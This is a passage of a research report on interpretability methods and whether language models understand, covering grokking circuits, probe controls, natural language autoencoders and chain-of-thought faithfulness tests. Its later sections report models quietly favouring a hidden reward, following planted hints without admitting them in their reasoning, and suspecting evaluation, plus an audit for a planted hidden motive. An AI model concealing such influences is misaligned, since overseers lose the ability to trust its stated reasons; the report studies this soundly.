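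Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take similar criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under these criteria, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. A smoke alarm can misrepresent because its job is to detect fires and burnt toast can set it off. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it has no such job and so cannot be wrong. Researchers can test for misrepresentation by inserting activations from one input into the model's processing of another and checking whether the model makes the expected mistake.

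*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the label because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, and the label fits only the strongest activations. The model may still have a state it uses to represent the bridge, but weak activation of the feature during a conversation isn't enough to conclude that the model is representing the bridge at that moment.

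### Facts about the state of the world

A model can have a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge without having learned where it is. Beckmann and Queloz describe the MLPs as a switchboard that supplies such facts. In a simplified case, a single learned weight connects the bridge feature to a feature for "in San Francisco", so activating the first activates the second. Real models spread each link over many weights, but interventions have confirmed that MLPs make most of these links.

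Training fixes these links, but a model must also keep track of many things that change. The best evidence that a model can do this comes from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move traps one or more lines of the opponent's discs and turns them over. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They never gave it the board or the rules, but it reliably produced legal moves, even in games that followed an opening they had left out of its training.

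To show that the model tracked the board, researchers had to find the board in its activations and then change it there. Li's team could read the state of each square with elaborate probes, which had error rates as low as 1.7%, but simple probes failed. This left room for doubt, because an elaborate probe might construct something that the model itself never represents. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to finding jet streams in a climate model that has no variable for them. A team led by Neel Nanda then used simple probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. These probes read the board almost perfectly.

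Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the board, for example by changing the activations to switch a disc from black to white. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Li compares this to a crow that has overheard many games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. Someone finds seeds on its perch, laid out like the current board. When they move a few of the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new layout.

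Othello is a small, closed world, so the result shows only that next-token training can produce a model of a changing situation. Even there, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because cruder rules are enough when few empty squares remain.

### A network that learned to add

The third level is the most demanding because a model must replace many memorised facts with one procedure that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a network that learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. Sums above 112 wrap around, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113, or 13.

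In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It had only one layer, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with their answers. The training data didn't explain addition or indicate that the symbols were numbers.

The network soon got every training sum right, but for thousands of passes through the training data it did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of them discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

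A table of memorised sums could not have answered the unseen ones, so the network must have found some method. Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was. The network places each number *n* on a circle and records its position as a cosine and a sine:

cos(w × n) and sin(w × n), where w = 2πk ÷ 113

The whole number *k* sets the size of each step. When k = 1, counting from 0 to 113 goes once around the circle, and when k = 14 it goes around 14 times. To add two numbers *a* and *b*, the network adds their angles, using two rules from school trigonometry:

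cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score that depends on how close *c* lies to the result:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

Take 55 + 71 on the circle with k = 14, where each step turns 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6 degrees. Fifty-five steps make six full turns and another 293.1 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.392 and a sine of −0.920. Seventy-one steps make eight full turns and another 286.7 degrees, which gives 0.288 and −0.958. The two rules then yield:

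cosine of the sum = 0.392 × 0.288 − (−0.920) × (−0.958) = −0.768

sine of the sum = (−0.920) × 0.288 + 0.392 × (−0.958) = −0.640

These are the coordinates of the point at 219.8 degrees, where 13 lies on this circle. The number 126 lies at the same point because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns, so the network never has to subtract 113.

One circle is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. On the circle with k = 14, the number 21 lies only about three degrees from 13 and scores almost as well. The network therefore used five circles and added up the scores. This table shows the result for three candidate answers, counting all the circles equally for simplicity:

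| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

The numbers 13 and 21 lie very close together on the circle with k = 14 but almost opposite each other on the circle with k = 35.

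### Checking the circuit

Other methods would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence from inside the network that it used this method. They found that the final step, from the neurons to the scores, depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. The formulas for a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity along those directions.

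They then intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the network's error much larger, but removing everything else cut the error by 70%, so the rest had apparently only been adding error. When they erased the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than guessing evenly among all 113 answers would have. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values they calculated from sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

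Repeating some of these removals on copies of the network saved during training showed when the circuit had formed. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. The circuit then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while the error on unseen sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement on unseen sums came after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. A training penalty on large weights caused this change, because the circuit needs less weight than thousands of stored sums. Without this penalty or something like it, the sudden improvement never occurred.

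This history is strong evidence that behaviour can mislead. At pass 9,000, anyone testing the network on unseen sums would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the circuit was already there. A defender of the ability-based account can reply that a circuit that doesn't yet give right answers isn't understanding, just as we hesitate to say that someone who misapplies Newton's law understands it. But even they would want to know about the circuit, because it is a sign of what the network will soon be able to do. Nanda and colleagues had no way, however, to predict when the jump would come.

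Later researchers found similar circuits elsewhere. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other operations, such as combining two shuffles of a set of objects, for which circles are not enough. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers also used periodic features and the same trigonometric rules. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with different settings can learn different circuits for the same sums, though it argues that these circuits share a more abstract algorithm. A network's success at modular addition therefore doesn't show exactly how it adds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also finds that incompatible explanations of a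 single network can pass the same tests.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number do so by turning multiplication into addition. They use *discrete logarithms*, which replace each number with the exponent that produces it from a fixed base. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, the exponent for 2 is 2 (3² is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2) and the exponent for 6 is 3 (3³ is 27, which leaves a remainder of 6). To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Earlier analyses had found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear circuit, which made the method seem messier than the one for addition. Once the numbers were arranged by their exponents, the circuit was as clean as the one for addition. Researchers who find no principle in a network may therefore have analyzed it in the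 wrong way.

### Explanations inside a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any network that generalises contains an explanation of its own answers. A network can succeed on new cases only if it has captured some regularity in its training data, and a regularity makes it possible to compress the data. The positions of a swinging pendulum over an hour would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position can replace it. The steps by which a network uses such regularities explain its output, so researchers can try to extract this explanation instead of inventing one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the *ur-explanation*, from the German prefix for "original".

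Researchers' explanations of a model can be judged by their *explanatory faithfulness*, which is how closely the intermediate states they predict at each layer match the model's actual activations over a given range of inputs. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs.

The adding network shows the difference. The textbook procedure is to add 55 and 71, divide the result by 113 and keep the remainder. As an explanation of the network, this is behaviourally faithful because it gives the same answers. It is not explanatorily faithful, because it includes a step at which the value is 126 and not yet 13, whereas 126 and 13 are the same point on all of the network's circles. Nanda and colleagues' account comes close to explanatory faithfulness, and few others do.

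The standard is also stricter than the one this report has used so far for a model's own reasons. "Dallas is in Texas" can correctly describe part of what produced the answer "Austin" without predicting the activations at every layer. How close the match must be also depends on the purpose, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. Someone certifying a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a chatbot.

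More importantly for the model-based account, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an ur-explanation may sometimes consist of memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Finding out how a network reached its answer therefore doesn't by itself show that it understood the subject. They also admit that a network might depend on "alien concepts" that no human could grasp. They conjecture that few such concepts matter, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this.

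### Good circuits among bad ones

The adding network had one task and a training penalty that favoured a compact solution. A large language model has many tasks and enormous capacity for memorising answers, so it can run several mechanisms for the same task at once. Large models combine several methods even to add two ordinary numbers. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" and concede that it complicates any claim that a model understands.

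A language model can contain a principle of logic and still get some logic problems wrong. Researchers have identified a circuit in language models that follows the form of an argument regardless of its subject. It should accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions", because the conclusion follows from the premises, however silly they are. But models are less likely to accept this argument than a sensible one about apples and fruit, because other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible and can override this circuit.

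Researchers can sometimes partly separate a model's memorization from its reasoning. In 2025 work that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite texts word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

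Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is too broad to ask whether language models understand. They ask which mechanisms produce a given model's answers to a given task, much as Chen and colleagues recommend specifying what is supposed to understand what. The doctor would need to know that a good circuit for diagnosis produced the diagnosis in front of her, not just that the model contains one, since a cruder circuit could have produced it instead.

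Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles that a model acquired in training from principles that it discovers while working on a new problem. They doubted that language models were good at discovering principles this way, citing the models' difficulties with ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. That evidence is out of date, because newer models have scored far higher on ARC. But a high score doesn't show what kind of mechanism a model uses to solve the puzzles.

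### Does a compact circuit amount to understanding?

Nothing inside the adding network makes its symbols stand for numbers. The same weights would work if the symbols stood for notches on a wheel or days in a 113-day cycle. A sceptic can conclude that the network manipulates symbols and that only the researchers understand them as sums. The same worry applies to language models, because the bridge feature might represent how people write about the bridge rather than the bridge itself.

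*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) clarifies the objection by distinguishing a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the content, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents. Interventions can show that a vehicle affects the output, but establishing what it represents also requires a theory of what gives a representation its content, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

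Some theories hold that a representation gets its content from having the same structure as the thing it represents. These theories work well for the adding network. Wheels and calendars can share the pattern of addition modulo 113 with numbers, so a network that doesn't distinguish between them leaves out nothing about the pattern. The theories work less well for the bridge because it is one particular object, and a different bridge with similar relations to other things might fit the model's internal structure just as well.

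Another reply, which Beckmann and Queloz take from Mollo and Millière, appeals to the history of training. Training keeps the internal states that improve predictions, so those states acquire a function, somewhat as a heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped well were selected. A state with a function can fail at it, which meets Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible. But training selects for predicting text, so a sceptic can accept that the bridge feature has a function and maintain that this function is to track talk about the bridge rather than the bridge itself.

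A longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. In the adapted version, a network's success on new cases would be a miracle if its internal states did not correspond to things in the world. The argument is less convincing for networks than for physics, because shallow rules of thumb also predict well in familiar conditions, and an accurate model of how people write might be enough to explain a network's success at predicting text. It is strongest where researchers have checked the correspondence directly, as they did by editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

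Even if the meaning problem has a solution, the circuit may not be enough to count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz say that it "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". It unifies many facts under one principle and applies that principle to new cases. But a pocket calculator also follows a compact procedure, and hardly anyone credits it with understanding arithmetic. The network learned its procedure, while engineers built the calculator's, but a model-based account limited to present internal organisation cannot give any weight to that difference in origin.

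The network also lacks some of the abilities on Alison Hills's list. It can reach the right answer in a similar case, but it cannot follow or give an explanation of why 55 + 71 comes to 13, and it cannot handle a clock with 114 hours without retraining. People who understand modular addition connect it to ordinary addition, clocks and much else. Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, so by their own standard a circuit with so few of them can have only a very thin kind of understanding.

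The thin kind of understanding still matters when deciding whether to trust an answer, because a system that works from the right principle is more likely to be right about new cases. Nanda and colleagues could show that their network worked from the right principle because the network was small, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and even then the analysis took a great deal of manual work. Nobody has a comparably complete account of how a large language model reaches a medical diagnosis.

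## The doubt that looking inside can settle the question

Suppose researchers offered the doctor such an account of her diagnosis. A sceptic would ask how they could have found out if it was wrong. The sceptic's worry is that interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of almost any network, even one that has learned nothing. The sceptic can still accept that something definite happens inside the model and that it would be useful to know what.

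### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the task. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If every test has a one in twenty chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests of noise will produce about 500 false positives unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

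*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers are making similar mistakes. Its simplest example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed this network 300 sentences from film reviews and found patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe could also predict the sentiment from the activations better than chance. The network had no grasp of film reviews, but even a random network turns different words into different activations. A probe can learn which activations go with words such as "awful", and a researcher might then credit the network with what the probe learned.

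Correcting for the number of tests removes the stray correlations. But a probe can also do far better than chance on a random network, and the correction doesn't help with that. The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of it instead of with guessing. Researchers run their method on the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy. They then run the same method on a number of copies, *B*, that have the same architecture but random weights, and calculate:

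p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + B)

If seven out of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test doesn't have to take much compute, because 20 random copies are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

The researchers applied this test to a trained BERT. Probes for positive and negative reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers.

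A third experiment had a more encouraging result. The researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, as it read their names. They scored the probes by *R²*, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. R² was already about 0.45 for the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. It fell to about 0.38 after those numbers passed through randomised layers, but the trained layers raised it slightly, and the last trained layers scored clearly higher than the corresponding randomised ones. Training had therefore given the layers some ability to improve the model's information about where places are, but comparing the probes only with guessing would have attributed all of that information to the layers.

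Random networks are a problem for sparse autoencoders as well as probes. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to find seemingly interpretable features in random networks. Interventions are less likely to mislead, because forcing up a feature in a random network would not make it produce text claiming to be a bridge. But even a random network can pass intervention tests if researchers have enough freedom in how they match its activations to the steps of an algorithm.

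### Several explanations of one network

A trained network contains a mechanism, but several incompatible descriptions of it may pass the same tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained the networks on simple logical tasks such as "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

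One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might run. They found a total of 159 perfect matches, where swapping in activations from another input changed the output exactly as it should if the network were running that algorithm.

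Some of this disagreement is only about labels. One algorithm computes "at least one input is on, and not both", and another computes "neither both nor none". In one network, for which the paper lists every match, these two can describe the same neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's values counts as true. Other matches place the steps in different neurons, so they do conflict.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this comparison had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models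 may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

*Dead Salmons* includes an even smaller example that shows both how the problem arises and what can fix it. A network copies its input to two components, A and B, and turns its output on if either of them is on. One researcher switches B off, sees that the network still works and concludes that A is the circuit. Another switches A off and concludes that it is B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But the researchers can also force a component on while the input is off:

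| | Input on | Input off | Input off, A forced on | Input off, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network does | on | off | on | on |
| Prediction if only A matters | on | off | on | off |
| Prediction if only B matters | on | off | off | on |
| Prediction if either is enough | on | off | on | on |

Only the last explanation is right in every column. More varied interventions can therefore rule out rival explanations, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that until researchers find them, they report every explanation that fits rather than picking one.

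Having several explanations that fit the same model doesn't always matter. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or steer a model can accept several explanations of it. The doctor can too, as long as they agree on what she wants to know. If the model uses her patient's blood results in every explanation that fits, she can conclude that it used them. But if it uses them in one explanation and recognises a published case in another, she still doesn't know whether the model's stated reason is faithful.

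### Descriptions in plain English

Circuits and attribution graphs take experts a long time to read, so a method that describes activations in ordinary English is attractive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation and the code is English text.

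The method uses two further copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in its prompt, in place of the numbers for a word, and writes four or five short snippets describing it. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only this description and outputs a list of numbers. The closer this list is to the original activation, the higher the verbaliser's reward. The two copies train together, so the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that help the reconstructor, and the reconstructor learns to use them.

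The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the variance explained is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early attempts the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read a text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. Training on these summaries alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. A penalty in later training kept the verbaliser's writing close to where it had started. The descriptions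 are in fluent English because of how the researchers set up the training, so their fluency isn't evidence that they are accurate.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presented the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text" but warned that the descriptions can be wrong. In one case, the verbaliser wrote that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not.

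### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a philosophical objection to this method that is more basic than its occasional errors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they argue that the reward favours descriptions that pick out the right activation, whether or not they correctly describe what it does. They imagine a description which says first that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and second that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

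Evidence suggests that identifying an activation is easier than describing it well. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

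Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make the descriptions more truthful either. When Fraser-Taliente's team deleted individual claims about the text from the descriptions, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. Training should therefore have encouraged true claims, but the rate of false ones stayed roughly flat throughout. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a worse result from repeating the method on three open models, where invented content increased as reconstruction improved. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but claims about what the model is doing with the text are harder to check, and people most want to rely on those.

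Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing those by other means, and they did so in several cases:

- **A planned rhyme.** Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half of the time.
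- **An ignored calculation.** The model gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this.
- **A reply in Russian.** An early version of the model answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.
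- **A hidden reward.** The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one without mentioning this. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers. The setup was fragile, however, and the original behaviour did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

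Šekrst and Geld accept that these tests show more than the reconstruction score does. But they reject the suggestion by Fraser-Taliente's team that the reward experiment shows a *belief* about rewards, because the steered activation might instead represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers. This is a good objection to the word "belief", and Friedman and Duede's point about acceptance supports it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that information about the reward influenced the answer, which is what matters for faithfulness.

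The objection is stronger when the hypothesis is about what the model believes. Anthropic uses the method to estimate how often Claude suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The descriptions indicated this on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it, for example by steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test and by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. The estimates generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the estimates would have moved the same way if the activations merely registered that a prompt looked artificial. Trying the method on real requests that look artificial could help distinguish the two possibilities.

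They also argue that the advice to check a description by other means fails where it matters most, because nobody has an independent record of a deceptive model's aims. Anthropic would presumably reply by citing an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden motive in a model and asked an AI auditor to find it. Given the descriptions but not the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic. This is good evidence that the descriptions provide useful leads. But the auditor failed more than four times out of five, and the researchers could recognise a success only because they had planted the motive.

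Šekrst and Geld propose a solution that builds on the rhyme experiment. Researchers would change the part of a description that concerns what an activation does, then run the edited description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported that part. If it changes, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the description implies. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also evaluates descriptions claim by claim, but it tests only whether a claim is true of the activation and helps to reconstruct it. A claim about what the model then does with the activation would still need the steering test.

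### Present, attributed, perturbable, used

Steering tests need controls of their own, because almost any large enough change to an activation will change the output somehow. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how misleading the results can be without them. The study asks whether a model that explains an answer makes use of what caused the answer, and separates four claims that are easy to run together:

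- The cause is **present** if researchers can read it from the model's activations.
- It is **attributed** if they can trace most of its measured effect to a few components.
- An activation is **perturbable** if changing it changes the explanation.
- The cause is **causally used** if the explanation depends on that particular cause, so that substituting a different one changes the explanation accordingly.

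An activation can matter to an explanation without supplying the information that researchers are looking for, just as a radio's power cable doesn't carry the news, even though cutting it stops the broadcast from being heard on that radio.

The experiment was a hint test with 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Before each question, the prompt said that a "domain expert" had concluded that a particular option was correct, but that option was always wrong. In three small open models, the hint raised the share of answers naming the expert's option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22% without it. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen that option. Their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases.

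These omissions are compatible with two different processes. The computation behind the explanation may have ignored the expert and built a case from the answer alone. Or it may have used the expert's opinion without mentioning it, as a person might choose arguments that suit a colleague's view and never name the colleague. Reading more explanations could not distinguish these, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for three kinds of evidence that the explanation used the hint. Each looked promising until it met its control:

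| Evidence | Promising result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the hint's effect on the explanation | The top components recovered 2.4 times as much of the effect as random ones | Repeat the comparison on other questions, with a minimum ratio of 2 | The ratio was 1.85, and the effect was too small relative to the noise |
| Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifts the explanation | A shift of 0.194 on the study's scale | Copy activations from a run in which the expert named another option | An almost identical shift of 0.189 |
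| A direction in the activations stands for the option the expert named, and erasing it shifts the explanation | R² of about 0.95 and a small but reliable shift | Erase a direction fitted to scrambled records of what the expert had said | 61% to 76% of the same shift |

The last row, from Llama-3.2-3B, is the most instructive because the evidence looked so strong. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that distinguish one named option from another, then erased them from the activation at the end of the question. The test measured how far this moved the model's next-word prediction, at the start of the explanation, towards what it would have been if the expert had named a different option. The prediction moved 0.28% of the way. This is tiny, but many studies would have stopped at this result, because the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero and larger than that of erasing a random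 direction with a similar geometry.

Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure after scrambling the records of which option the expert had named. A direction fitted to scrambled records can't represent the expert's choice, so its effect must come from something else. The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect, which left only about 0.1% of the full effect of changing the hint for the expert's choice to explain. The study had required in advance that the scrambled direction reproduce less than half of the original effect. The control wasn't perfect, because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, but the edits to the activations were about the same size.

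The R² of 0.95 didn't make up for this, because it measures only how easily researchers can read the option from the activations. The prompt contained the letter of that option, so an early layer would be expected to contain it too. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model that Eftekharizadeh tested later, R² was almost as high at 0.94, although the hint had less than half as much influence on the answers. Any direction that researchers choose because it is easy to read needs the same caution, including those they use to look for motivated reasoning.

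The smaller model was also the only one to pass. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the information about the expert's choice instead of erasing it, the effect was clearly larger than that of either control direction, but only about 0.05% of the effect of changing the hint itself. The edit was also about three times as large as the edits along scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along random ones, so it may have had more effect just because it was larger. Eftekharizadeh reports this problem alongside the pass and leaves the rule unchanged. In all of these comparisons, changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the model might have responded to the agreement rather than the option.

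Eftekharizadeh concludes that the study did not establish that explanations use the hint, but does not claim that they ignore it. The edits changed one direction at one position, and a model could store or use the information elsewhere. The hint also remained in the prompt while the model wrote its explanation, so attention heads could have read it there, bypassing the edited activation. The failed tests are therefore weak evidence that the explanations ignored the expert, but strong evidence that readable information and a measurable shift are not enough to show that a model used the information.

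Some of the best results in interpretability already come closer to meeting this standard. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". An edit that only disrupted the model would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state they had put in. Such specific predictions are harder to make about explanations, where the information may affect only the choice of words.

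### What to ask of internal evidence

*Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its demands, since researchers need freedom to look for hypotheses before they test them. Anyone who presents internal evidence as a reason to believe something about a model should be able to answer these questions:

- Is the claim that information is present, that a component matters or that the model used the information, and does the evidence support that claim rather than a weaker one?
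- Does the method give a clearly better result on the trained model than on a randomised copy, or than with scrambled labels?
- Which other explanations fit the same results, and has an intervention ruled them out?
- Did the intervention change the output in the particular way that the explanation predicts, and by more than an equally large edit without the relevant information?
- Did the researchers fix the method and the standard for success before they saw the final test data?
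- If a model wrote the explanation, has anyone tested it by something other than the score that trained the model to write it?
- Which models, layers and tasks does the evidence cover, and do the researchers report a failed test as "not established" rather than "absent"?

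## Whether written reasoning produces the answer: tests from the outside

Eftekharizadeh's models explained their answers after giving them. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could have produced the answer. But coming first doesn't make it the cause, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model may have settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning, or the answer may depend on something the reasoning leaves out. Researchers can look for both problems without access to the model's activations by changing the text the model reads, including its own reasoning, and checking whether the answer changes.

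### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to the prompts for reasoning problems, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes this as a test of the simple view that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If a bias changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning, it seems to have affected the answer in some other way.

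The hint test is a more systematic version. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models in four steps, which an invented question can illustrate:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Asked which planet has the shortest day, the model correctly chooses Jupiter.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, say Neptune, and ask again with a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is Neptune.
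3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model switches to Neptune. If it stays with Jupiter or switches to Mars, leave the case out.
4. Read the reasoning from the second run. If it relies on the professor's opinion, the model has admitted using the hint. If it says only that Neptune's fierce winds show how fast the planet spins, the model has not.

The result is the share of influential hints that the model admits:

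admission rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning admits the hint) ÷ (all influenced answers)

In Young's study, hints changed 10,276 answers and the reasoning admitted this in 7,161 cases, a rate of 69.7%.

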